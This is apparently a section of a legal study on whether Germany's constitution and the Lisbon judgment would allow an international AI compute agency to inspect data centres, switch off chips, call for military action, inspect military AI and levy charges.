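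Europol, the EU's police agency, cannot arrest anyone or search a building. Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits it to supporting national forces. It may operate in a country only in agreement with that country's authorities, which have exclusive responsibility for coercive measures. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity Grid*, a form that accompanies its latest Europol reform, likewise leaves executive law enforcement powers with the member states.

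The Commission proposed that reform on 24 June 2026, after a narrower amendment in 2025. The reform would replace the whole Europol regulation and give the agency authorised access to national data. Police officers who have worked at Europol would staff new support offices in the member states, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*. But the explanatory memorandum in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that the reform gives Europol no coercive powers, and Agence Europe reports that the draft regulation rules them out.

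Critics still think the reform goes too far. *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (Protect Not Surveil coalition, 2026) argues that the reform puts the Commission increasingly at odds with the treaties, which give Europol only a supporting role. This complaint is mainly about data, but it matters for an AI agency too. Even with no police officers of its own, an agency that keeps the register of every large chip cluster and reads the power meters could largely decide which sites the German police investigate.

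Frontex, the EU's border agency, employs armed officers. Under its 2019 regulation, they follow the instructions of the country where they work and may use force only with that country's consent, under its law and normally in the presence of its border guards. EUbusiness, describing the plan for this corps, lists identity checks, refusals of entry, patrols and the interception of people who cross the border irregularly, all under the host state's authority and control.

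The regulation also includes what *Frontex takes command* (2026) calls a "right to intervene". If a country ignores recommendations to correct weaknesses at its borders, the other EU governments can adopt binding measures on a proposal from the Commission. The article concludes that Frontex officers could possibly be deployed without the host's consent. But the host is still expected to agree an operational plan with Frontex. If it refuses, Frontex cannot enter by force, and the remedy is for other countries to bring back checks at their borders with it.

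On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed a much larger Frontex, with 17,500 staff by 2034 and eventually 30,000 (Salzano, *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation*, 2026). Reserve officers at the member states' disposal would make up 17,000 of the 30,000 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal. Salzano objects that it enlarges the agency without repairing its "de facto immunity from accountability", and recalls that the EU's own anti-fraud office called Frontex "disloyal to the Union". This is some evidence for the German judges' worry about responsibility, because agency staff and national officers who work side by side can each blame the other.

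### Competition and nuclear inspectors

European Commission officials who suspect a cartel may enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. Regulation 1/2003 gives them these powers but does not let them force entry. If the company resists, the member state must help them, with police if necessary, and must first obtain a court's authorisation where its own law requires it. The Commission can also fine a company for obstruction. In 2008 it fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal.

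International inspectors have also visited German nuclear sites for decades. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, but it still has an enrichment plant at Gronau, a fuel factory at Lingen and stores of spent fuel. The IAEA inspects these sites under a 1973 agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, and the Euratom members that have no nuclear weapons. Germany can object to individual inspectors and send officials to accompany those it accepts. If Germany shut the inspectors out, the IAEA's board could report the refusal to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors could not force their way in.

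Euratom has stronger powers. Under Article 81 of its 1957 treaty, Commission inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people involved with nuclear material. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission may issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

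Article 83 allows Euratom to place a company under outside administration for up to four months. The Commission did this in 1990 to the operator of the Lingen fuel factory, after nuclear material had left the country without the required notice. The European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993.

Euratom shows that Germany can accept far-reaching outside supervision of a dangerous technology. It is weaker evidence of what the Constitutional Court would allow in a new treaty, because Germany joined half a century before the Lisbon judgment. Euratom also covers a small number of sites and excludes material intended for defence. An agency that supervised every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips would reach many more companies, as well as universities.

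### The EU AI Act

The EU has recently taken on powers over AI companies themselves. They belong to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

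Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access to a model may extend to its source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The European Commission can require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These rules work through orders to the provider, backed by fines, rather than through officials visiting its premises.

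An amending regulation that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 introduced a power of entry. It also gives the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and of those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

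For the systems it does supervise, the AI Office can inspect business premises. Under *Article 75a* of the Artificial Intelligence Act, its officials can enter, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. These powers and their limits are similar to those of competition inspectors. If a company obstructs the inspection, the national authority has to help and may call the police. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office has to apply for it.

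The procedural rules were still unfinished in the autumn. Rijo reports that a draft of 12 October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a total of ten years.

The EU's newest inspection power, written for AI companies, still leaves force to the national police. This was a choice by EU legislators, not a ruling by the German Court, but it weakens the argument that an AI agency needs force of its own.

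The AI Act, however, would not stop an unlicensed training run. It does not require a licence for training, and it generally does not cover research and development before a company puts a model or system on the market. Germany would need new law to carry out a treaty that limits training itself.

### A suspected training run in Frankfurt

Suppose such a treaty is in force and power readings suggest an unlicensed training run in a Frankfurt data centre with 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips. At the rate Scher and colleagues calculate, these chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, so even short delays matter.

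The agency would first have to decide whom to notify. For visits beyond its routine inspections, the IAEA normally gives the state at least 24 hours' notice, and the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the host 24 hours to grant access. The AI Office has to inform the national authority in advance but can surprise the company. An agency acting alone could surprise both the state and the company, and Germany would lose its chance to reject an inspector or send an escort. While inspectors wait for access, the draft allows vans leaving the site to be stopped. This is ordinary police work, and foreign officials could hardly do it in Frankfurt without authority from the German police.

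Article 13 of the Basic Law, which declares the home inviolable, applies when the inspectors arrive. Since 1971 the Constitutional Court has extended a weaker form of this protection to business premises. Officials may make a routine visit without a judge's order if a statute allows it and defines its purpose and scope, the visit is necessary, and they come during normal business hours. A search, which means looking for something the occupant does not want to reveal, needs an order from a judge or, in urgent cases, from another authority named by statute. Reading the power meter at a declared data centre would be a visit, while going through the servers for a hidden training run would be a search.

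Some operators could not invoke Article 13. In 2018 the Court refused to hear a complaint by the American law firm Jones Day about a search of its Munich office, because companies based outside the EU generally cannot rely on this right. An American cloud provider would have a stronger claim to protection if a German subsidiary ran its Frankfurt site.

Existing EU inspectors can enter on their own authority if the operator lets them in. An AI agency with the same right would hold transferred sovereign powers, even if a German official escorted its inspectors, because the operator would owe the agency access. It would not hold such powers if a German official ordered the operator to give access and the inspectors came along as experts.

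In January 1987 the chemical company Hoechst, based in Frankfurt, turned away European Commission officials who were looking for evidence of a cartel. The Commission imposed a daily penalty, and the German cartel office asked a local court for a search warrant. The court at first refused, finding too few facts to support the suspicion, and the inspectors did not get in until April. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that the Commission needs the help of national authorities to search a company against its will and must respect national procedural guarantees.

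A training run that takes one week would be over long before a ten-week delay ended. An agency acting alone could avoid the delay only by bringing people who could force entry. None of the international bodies described above, not even Euratom, can force entry to a German company's premises.

A warrant need not take that long today. The AI Office may apply for one as a precaution, before anyone has refused an inspection. Under the Artificial Intelligence Act, the judge promptly checks that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask why the AI Office suspects the company. But the judge may not demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary, and only the EU's court reviews whether the decision to inspect is legal. German law also allows an urgent search without a judge. The Constitutional Court has kept this exception narrow since 2001, requiring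 specific facts that show waiting for an order would endanger the purpose of the search.

If the agency acted alone, no German judge would be involved. Euratom shows that an international judge can take over the task, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not assign it to anyone. The eternity clause does not list Article 13, so a transfer of powers could probably change some of the article's details. Dropping judicial control of searches altogether would be much harder to defend, because the clause protects basic elements of the rule of law. Separately, an international body must protect fundamental rights about as well as the Basic Law does.

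Once inside, the inspectors would want logs, code and perhaps the model weights. EU officials can copy records themselves. The AI Act restricts the use of this information to the purposes of the Act, and outside experts who evaluate models must keep it confidential. These rules might not reassure a German company facing inspectors from the United States and China, since anyone who copies the weights has the finished product. Germany could require the inspectors to examine the material on a computer under German control and leave the copies there. If the agency worked alone, the company would have to rely on whatever secrecy rules the treaty contained.

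Competition inspectors cannot seize a company's equipment, and the inspection powers in Article 75a go no further than sealing premises and records. German officers would have to seize the chips under a German statute, and the owner could challenge the seizure in a German court under the constitutional guarantee of property. A treaty could instead make the agency the owner of advanced chips and let companies use them. Euratom already formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that civilian companies use, and it can withdraw material from a company that breaks the rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not change who owns the chips, so agency staff who removed them would be taking a German company's property without any German decision.

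A shutdown order is easier to fit into existing practice, because international bodies already make similar binding decisions. The European Central Bank can withdraw a German bank's licence. The Constitutional Court accepted this system in 2019 on the basis that the rules, read strictly, did not transfer banking supervision to the EU completely. The AI Office can require a company to make an unlawful AI system inoperable, using powers taken from EU product safety law. However, only the German nuclear regulator, and not the IAEA, can order a German reactor to stop.

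The banking case suggests that an agency could be allowed to order the Frankfurt company to stop, subject to restrictions. The treaty would have to define which training runs the agency may stop, and the company would need access to a court. But a company that has already ignored the licensing rules may ignore the order as well. Under the existing models, penalties would then accumulate until a German authority cut the power.

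All these arrangements assume that Germany wants to help. A German government that secretly supported the training run would not send the police to end it. This is the best argument for giving an agency its own force, because foreign force becomes necessary if the German police are unwilling to act. But such a government could also keep the agency's officers out of the building, so its refusal makes a better case for a power that works from a distance.

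### Switching off chips from abroad

A remote switch would let the agency end the Frankfurt run without entering the building. Whether that would count as force is unsettled, and German law offers support for both answers.

One argument for calling a remote shutdown force is that it has the same result as an officer pulling the plug. Under section 12 of the federal Administrative Enforcement Act, an authority may carry out a required act itself where fines do not work, and the statute classes this as direct force. An agency that shuts down chips because the operator refuses to do so is doing much the same. German civil courts have also been suspicious of remote switches. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice struck down a contract clause that let a company remotely disable a rented electric car battery after ending the contract, partly because the customer would have to go to court to regain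 use of the car.

The federal statute on officers' use of direct force defines it as physical force, aids to physical force, and weapons. This arguably excludes a signal that stops a chip, since the signal injures nobody and may leave the chip undamaged. Engineers could also design chips that run only while they receive fresh permission at regular intervals. The agency would then stop a training run by not renewing permission, and few people would say that an authority uses force when it lets a licence expire.

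The first answer is more convincing for a switch that stops working chips against the operator's will, and the second for a permission that runs out. This distinction cannot settle the constitutional question, because an agency could then escape the limit by redesigning the chip. Paragraph 249 also covers the conditions for serious interference with fundamental rights, and either method can stop a company from using its property and running its business. Either can also harm others. If some of the 1,600 chips also process scans for a hospital, a crude switch may shut those down too, whereas an official in the building can leave them running.

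The status of this power therefore depends on whether a German authority must agree to its use. If the agency could disable chips in Germany on its own, the power would probably be closed. This is less certain than the ban on giving up the decision to deploy troops, because the judges never used such categorical language about the police. If a German regulator had to approve each use, the power would be restricted, and a court could review the regulator's decision.

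Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should approve any disabling of chips, which would fit this solution if Germany were one of them. But a government hiding a training run could withhold its approval. The treaty could treat an unjustified refusal as a breach, but the other states would then have to rely on diplomatic pressure and sanctions, as they do when a country shuts out nuclear inspectors.

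## Military deployment and the inspection of military AI

If sanctions fail to stop a government that is hiding a training run, the states behind an AI agency may consider military force. Germany has less freedom to join them in this than in any other measure, because the Lisbon judgment protects no decision more strictly than the decision to send German soldiers into armed conflict abroad.

### The army of Parliament

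Under paragraph 254, Germany may deploy its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, abroad only in self-defence or within a system of mutual collective security, and every deployment needs the Bundestag's consent. The Court derived the consent requirement, which no article of the Basic Law states, from the constitution's rules on the armed forces as a whole in its judgment of 12 July 1994. Wiefelspütz explains in *Der konstitutive wehrverfassungsrechtliche Parlamentsbeschluss* that this judgment also largely settled a fierce dispute over whether armed missions abroad were lawful. The judges reasoned that if Germany may join a system of collective security, it may also take on the tasks that usually come with membership, including military missions under the system's rules.

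The self-defence ground has been less clear. According to an expert statement published by the Bundestag, nothing in the case law ties that ground to a formally declared state of defence.

The judges call the Bundeswehr an "army of Parliament" (*Parlamentsheer*), meaning that the government does not have sole control over its use. Their reasons, given in paragraph 254, are that a deployment affects the lives of soldiers and other people and can draw Germany into serious entanglements.

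Under paragraph 382, the Bundestag must consent as soon as there are specific reasons to expect that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. The Federal Constitutional Court applied this test in May 2008 to German crew members on NATO surveillance aircraft that had guarded Turkish airspace around the start of the Iraq war in 2003. The government had treated the flights as routine and had not sought the Bundestag's consent. The Court ruled that it should have, and that judges may fully review whether soldiers could expect to be drawn into fighting. By contrast, Germany has been building up a permanent brigade in Lithuania since 2025, planned at about 4,800 soldiers, without a Bundestag vote on a mandate, because the government does not expect them to fight there.

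Under the one exception in paragraph 383, the government may provisionally decide on a deployment itself in cases of imminent danger, so that Germany can still defend itself and meet its alliance commitments. The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 requires it to then seek the Bundestag's approval without delay and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. The government used the exception in February 2011, when two military aircraft flew 132 people out of the Libyan desert. In 2015 the Court held that the government did not have to seek approval afterwards, because the mission was already over, but did have to inform the Bundestag.

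The 2005 act also lists what a request to the Bundestag must contain, including the area of operations, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can recall the troops later.

No treaty may move the decision to deploy German troops to a supranational body. In paragraph 388, the German Federal Constitutional Court considers a reading of the Lisbon Treaty under which the Council could order missions with national troops. The Council would have to decide unanimously, and the German representative would have to vote against any decision that bypassed the Bundestag. The other governments could not remove this veto through the passerelle clauses, which do not cover military decisions. According to paragraph 391, Germany may not take part in an ordinary treaty amendment that would introduce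 majority voting on military missions.

Germany may still promise to help an ally. The judges accepted the EU's mutual defence clause because it goes no further than Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which lets each member choose what kind of help to give. Paragraph 255 also permits joint headquarters, pooled forces and joint arms purchases, which are compatible with the rule because the Bundestag still votes before German soldiers go into action.

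It is less certain whether parliament could give up the decision on military deployments by amending the Basic Law. *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, by a commission at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, reads the Lisbon judgment as placing the Bundestag's consent in the untouchable core of constitutional identity. The judges come close to saying this in paragraph 255, where they rely on the requirements of peace and democracy, but they do not cite the eternity clause there. The judgment does not settle whether an amendment could give the decision to the German government, which is a different question from transferring it to a foreign body.

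### The rule in practice

A harder case arose after the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, when France invoked the EU's mutual defence clause. On 1 December the German government decided to send up to 1,200 soldiers to support the campaign against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. The Bundestag approved the mission on 4 December by 445 votes to 145, with seven abstentions. A German ship then protected a French aircraft carrier, while German aircraft flew reconnaissance and refuelled the coalition's fighter jets.

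The parliamentary group DIE LINKE argued that the mission was not part of any recognised system of collective security. In September 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the application as inadmissible. The group had not shown that the government had concluded a new treaty or gone beyond an existing one without parliament, and it could not use a dispute between organs of the state to obtain a general review of the mission's legality. The judges added that it was "at least tenable" to regard the EU as a system of mutual collective security. They also confirmed the Lisbon judgment's rule on the Bundestag's consent.

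*Die Linke v. Federal Government and Federal Parliament (Counter Daesh)*, a case note on the order, calls the outcome expected and the reasoning significant. Under that reasoning, the Court reviews the legal grounds for a mission only loosely. It asked whether the government's reading of the UN Charter was tenable, not whether it was correct. The Court strictly protects the Bundestag's right to vote on a mission, but it leaves most of the argument about whether the mission is justified to the Bundestag's members.

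The Bundestag also has a right to know about missions at the planning stage. In October 2022 the Court ruled that the government had violated this right by withholding a planning document for an EU naval mission against people smugglers in the Mediterranean.

Governments have sometimes wanted more freedom to deploy troops without parliament's approval. In 2015 a commission chaired by the former defence minister Volker Rühe suggested that service in multinational headquarters should not normally need approval, but parliament never passed the bill based on the commission's report. The Bundestag was still voting on missions one by one in 2026. That June it extended the mandates for Kosovo and Bosnia by a year, according to DPA's *German parliament extends Bundeswehr missions in the Balkans* (2026).

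### Force against a state that breaks the limits

Suppose an AI agency discovers a forbidden training run abroad, and its council orders every member to supply troops for a raid on the data centre. If such orders legally bound Germany, joining the agency would violate the Basic Law even if the council never issued one, because the Bundestag would no longer be free to decide whether to send troops. If the council could only ask for troops, the government would put the request to the Bundestag, which could refuse. Germany could join such an agency by an ordinary act of approval.

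A treaty could also oblige Germany to help but let it choose whether to provide money, intelligence, transport or troops, as NATO's Article 5 does. Refusing to send soldiers might then be embarrassing, but paragraph 387 of the judgment distinguishes political expectations from legal duties, and only a legal duty takes the decision away from the Bundestag.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues stays within this limit because its Executive Council can recommend military strikes, but no party has to carry them out.

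Parliament voted on the 2015 mission only three days after the government's decision. This is some evidence against the objection, which supporters of a stronger agency could raise, that parliaments are too slow for a training run that may finish within days. When a decision is needed sooner, the government can use the exception for imminent danger.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. They are among the measures in the draft treaty, and a Bundeswehr unit could carry one out without any soldier leaving Germany. The Lisbon judges did not consider this case, but their reasons in paragraph 254 suggest that the Bundestag would have to approve an attack that could start an armed conflict, because the risk of entanglement does not depend on where the soldiers are.

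A raid would need a legal ground as well as a vote. According to the 2019 order, a system of collective security must serve peace, and Germany may not remain in one that starts preparing wars of aggression. Bombing a data centre that has not been used in an attack is difficult to justify. The attackers would need authorisation from the UN Security Council, the consent of the state concerned, or a theory of self-defence under which a training run is treated like an imminent armed attack. The draft treaty relies partly on consent, because its parties accept in advance that others may act against them.

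Germany would be giving the same consent for its own territory, but the deployment rule would not apply because no German soldiers would be involved. Human dignity and the right to life are more relevant. In 2006 the Court struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, holding that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save other people. In a foreign strike on a staffed data centre in Frankfurt, another state would do the killing. But Germany has a constitutional duty to protect the lives of people on its territory, and it could hardly reconcile this with a promise to tolerate such a strike. Negotiators could reduce the problem by limiting action on German soil to measures that endanger nobody, such as seizing chips with German help.

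The Bundestag's vote does not cover allied forces that operate from Germany. In 1984 the Court accepted the stationing of American nuclear missiles in West Germany, although the American president would have decided whether to use them. In July 2025 it rejected a complaint by two Yemenis about American drone strikes that relied on Ramstein air base. The judges held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from such strikes, but only if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The United States could therefore probably use its German bases in an attack on a foreign data centre without a vote in the Bundestag.

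### Inspecting military AI

Nothing in the judgment's passages on the armed forces deals with inspections, so their status is a matter of inference.

The case against international inspections of military AI starts from the state's monopoly on military force, which paragraph 249 of the judgment protects. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, steer drones and identify targets. Someone who knows how a system recognises a tank may also learn how to hide one from it. An inspector who passed such knowledge to a rival state could therefore weaken Germany's defences without giving any orders. If the agency could also demand changes to the software or switch it off, it could stop a mission that the Bundestag had approved.

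The opposing argument relies on paragraph 255, where the judges reserve only "the decision on the respective specific deployment" for the Bundestag. They allow Germany to run joint command centres and buy weapons with other states. Both involve sharing more of its military affairs than an inspection would, since inspectors don't command anyone. Article 24(2) of the Basic Law also expressly permits Germany to accept limits on its sovereignty to secure peace.

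This second argument is convincing as long as the inspectors only look and report. Their findings may have political consequences, but German soldiers still take orders from German commanders. The argument fails once the agency can act on what it finds. A reasonable test for any power over military AI is whether the agency could use that power to start, stop or change a German military operation.

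A duty to admit inspectors passes this test and would need only an ordinary act of approval. A power to disable software that the Bundeswehr is using on a mission fails it and should count as closed, because a right to approve missions means little if someone else can make them impossible. A power to order Germany to retire a forbidden system would be restricted, so the treaty would have to define which systems the power covers and leave enough time to replace them.

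In one respect, the Constitution makes it easier for inspectors to enter a barracks than a private data centre. The state runs the barracks, so the defence minister can order that they be let in, and they need no authority over a private company. But much military software is on the servers of the companies that develop it, where inspectors would face the same rules on searching business premises as at any civilian data centre.

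### The Chemical Weapons Convention in Germany

Foreign inspectors already visit German military sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, member states declare their relevant facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them. One German site is at Munster in Lower Saxony, where a Bundeswehr institute may produce small amounts of warfare agents to test protective equipment. A federally owned company destroys old munitions in the same town.

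A member can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The MIRI draft reverses this default by requiring both the United States and China to consent to each challenge inspection.

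The host country of a challenge inspection for chemical weapons learns of it at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The two sides then negotiate the boundary of the area to be inspected, and German officials could wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting it inside. In the meantime, the inspectors may watch the exits.

Inside, the host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the rules on managed access, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. The convention allows it to take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches.

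A German act of August 1994 implements these duties. It requires companies to supply data for the declarations and to admit the inspectors, and it sets penalties for violations. German officials accompany the inspectors throughout. The Bundeswehr's verification centre in Geilenkirchen provides the escorts at military sites, while companies deal mainly with the federal export control office.

Parliament approved the convention by an ordinary statute 15 years before the Lisbon judgment, and the judges did not suggest in 2009 that Germany had given up any control over its armed forces. The convention is strong evidence that Germany can accept inspections of this type, although the judges' silence is not a ruling. An AI agency could adopt most of the German arrangements unchanged, including the military escorts.

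The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is less reassuring about whether inspections work in a crisis. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again.

The removal of the Syrian chemical stock also shows the difference between an inspection and a military deployment. In April 2014 the Bundestag approved a mission of up to 300 soldiers so that a German frigate could help protect the American ship that was destroying some of the chemicals at sea. The Bundestag would also have to approve sending armed German soldiers to guard an AI agency's inspectors in a dangerous country, but not sending unarmed German experts as part of the inspection team.

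### Conventional arms and nuclear material

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and three other types of heavy weapon. Foreign officers counted these weapons at Bundeswehr bases at short notice, again with German escorts. A state could not refuse an inspection of a declared site, but it could refuse inspections elsewhere. Inspectors had no right to look into containers less than two metres across, because no tank would fit inside.

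Russia left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it. A weaker agreement, the Vienna Document, still provides for visits to military units and areas, but Russia no longer supplies data under it. The constitutional question never became serious, probably because counting tanks reveals little about how they fight and does not stop anyone from using them.

Inspectors could find and count the chips in a military data centre much as they counted tanks, but the count would not show what the chips had been used to produce.

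Euratom, by contrast, left the armed forces out. Article 84 of its treaty exempts material from safeguards while a state is specially processing it for defence, and afterwards if it is stored at a military site under an operational plan. In 2005 the European Court of Justice held that the treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all. France can therefore accept strict European supervision of its power stations while keeping its nuclear weapons exempt. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention also exempt defence.

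These exemptions are political choices, since the chemical inspections at Munster show that the Basic Law does not require them. An AI treaty with the same exemption would be easier to ratify, but it would let a government move a forbidden training run into a military data centre. Euratom has some protection against similar evasion because its accountants can notice when uranium leaves a civilian plant. But a company that gives a model to the army still has the original, so inspectors would not find anything missing.

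### Why software is harder to inspect

Chemical weapons leave physical evidence. Making them in quantity takes reactors, storage tanks and precursor chemicals, and traces can remain in the soil long after the weapons have gone. A government given twelve hours' notice of an inspection would have little time to clean a chemical plant. It could easily move a finished AI model in that time, because the model is a set of files that a soldier could copy onto a portable drive.

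Even an honest inspection goes out of date quickly. An inspector might confirm on Monday that a drone requires its operator's approval before it fires, and the army could install different software on Tuesday. The agency could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and check the installed software against it on later visits. That would reveal a changed file, but only on the drones the agency was allowed to examine. Armed forces also have legitimate reasons to update their software often, especially during a war.

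Managed access creates a worse problem. The convention's negotiators let hosts cover computers and log them off because the inspectors were looking for chemicals, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers. With too little access they could prove nothing, and full access could give a rival the finished weapon. Germany could confine the inspectors to a machine it controlled, as in a civilian data centre, but they would then have to trust that the model on it was the one deployed in the field.

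A model's purpose is also difficult to establish. Nerve agent shells have one obvious use, but one model might plan supply convoys and rank targets on the same day.

The comparison with chemical weapons works best for training AI models. A military cluster with thousands of chips needs buildings, cooling and a large power supply, so it cannot be moved as easily as software. Inspectors could check such a site for forbidden training runs without learning how German weapons choose their targets. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, so inspections would become less useful the closer they came to the battlefield. An agreement on military AI would therefore be easier to verify if it limited training rather than weapons software. It would also be easier to defend under the German constitution, because training is further removed from any operation that the Bundestag has approved.

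### Treaty limits and human control

Germany has often accepted treaty limits on its weapons and forces. In the 1990 treaty that settled the international terms of reunification, it renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and agreed to keep its armed forces to 370,000 people. It has also given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The Bundestag still decides when to send troops under all of these commitments. A ban on weapons that attack people without human approval would also leave that decision to the Bundestag, so Germany could accept it through an ordinary act of approval.

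If the agency could revise the ban itself, the 2019 order would provide some guidance. Under that order, the government may develop a collective security treaty without a new vote in parliament, as long as it stays within the treaty's original purpose and does not depart from its essential contents. Adding a new kind of guidance software to a list of banned weapons would probably stay within the purpose, but extending the ban from weapons to all military planning software probably would not.

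The United States and China have begun to discuss a limit of this kind. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China's account of those talks called for AI to remain under human control.

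Xi repeated the demand in Shenzhen in November, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless announced an agreement on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule is broader and would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second would perhaps cover only the start of a large operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

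The understanding does not bind Germany. If it became a treaty that Germany could join, the narrower rule would change little, because the Basic Law already requires several hundred members of parliament to vote before German forces join a major operation abroad. The wider rule would change more, because the Bundestag approves missions, not individual targets. It would restrict how German soldiers may fight, as the ban on mines already does, but German commanders would keep control of every operation.

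Verification would be difficult under either rule. A single software setting may be the only difference between a weapon that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not. Inspectors could read the training manuals and ask for records showing who approved each attack, but a government could falsify the records. An operator who has two seconds to confirm each target also has little real part in the decision. A useful treaty would have to specify how much time and information the operator needs. Inspectors could check both by watching a military exercise, without seeing the code.

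## Budget, social policy, education and media

Most proposals for an AI agency do not cover taxes, welfare or schools. But an agency needs money, and rules on AI can change how people work, learn and argue about politics. The agency could therefore enter the three remaining reserved areas even if its founders did not intend it to.

### Who decides what citizens pay

Paragraph 256 bars Germany from letting a supranational organisation "substantially determine" the type and amount of levies that citizens pay. The older translation uses "to a considerable extent", and neither version sets a numerical threshold. The German word for levies covers fees and other compulsory charges as well as taxes.

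The German Federal Constitutional Court bases this limit on elections. Parties compete over how much people should pay and what the state should give them in return, and the Bundestag settles both in the budget. The judges note that the budget debate, including the debate on borrowing, therefore becomes a debate about the government's policy as a whole.

The judgment still allows ordinary international obligations that cost money, and the cost can be small, as with membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts its regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Its *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025) proposes a scale for that year under which Germany's share is 5.475% and it owes €20.7 million plus $3.3 million. That comes to €24.0 million if a dollar counts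 as a euro, as it does in the IAEA's own totals.

The German federal budget for 2026 is €524.5 billion, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz über die Feststellung des Bundeshaushaltsplans für das Haushaltsjahr 2026* (2025). Germany's contribution to the IAEA is about €24 million, or 0.0046% of that. When the Bundestag passed the budget, it raised the government's draft by about €4.1 billion, 169 times the IAEA contribution, as the Bundestag's *Haushaltsgesetz 2026* (2025) shows. An AI agency with ten times the IAEA's budget would cost Germany about €240 million a year if it paid the same share, or less than 0.05% of federal spending.

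Germany cannot set its own contribution to the IAEA, because the General Conference approves the scale of contributions and Germany has one vote among 180 members. But the member states together keep the total budget low. For 2026 and 2027, they refused an increase to match rising prices, which cut the proposed budget by 3.8% a year.

### A fee, a fine, a tax and a share of profits

The Lisbon judgment permits a membership fee of this kind because the fee binds the state rather than its citizens, the Bundestag can estimate it in advance, and nearly all revenue and spending remain open to debate among German voters.

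Fines on companies differ from levies because they punish a breach, and a company can avoid them by following the rules. The power to impose fines is already restricted, and the budget rule adds little to those restrictions. The budget rule might become relevant if the agency depended on fines for its income, which would give it a reason to write rules that companies were likely to break.

A compute tax set by the agency comes closer to the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no levy on companies, so this case is hypothetical. If the agency charged 10 cents for every hour an advanced chip runs, the Frankfurt data centre with 1,600 chips would owe about €1.4 million a year. Even if the operator passed the cost on to its customers, the agency would not control a substantial part of what Germans pay.

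The European Coal and Steel Community, which operated from 1952 to 2002, set a precedent for such a tax by charging coal and steel producers directly. Its treaty capped the levy at 1% of the average value of their products unless the governments approved a higher rate by a two-thirds majority. This precedent suggests that a compute tax with a narrow base and a fixed ceiling is restricted rather than closed. It does not prove that the Court would accept a new levy today, because Germany joined the Community long before the Lisbon judgment.

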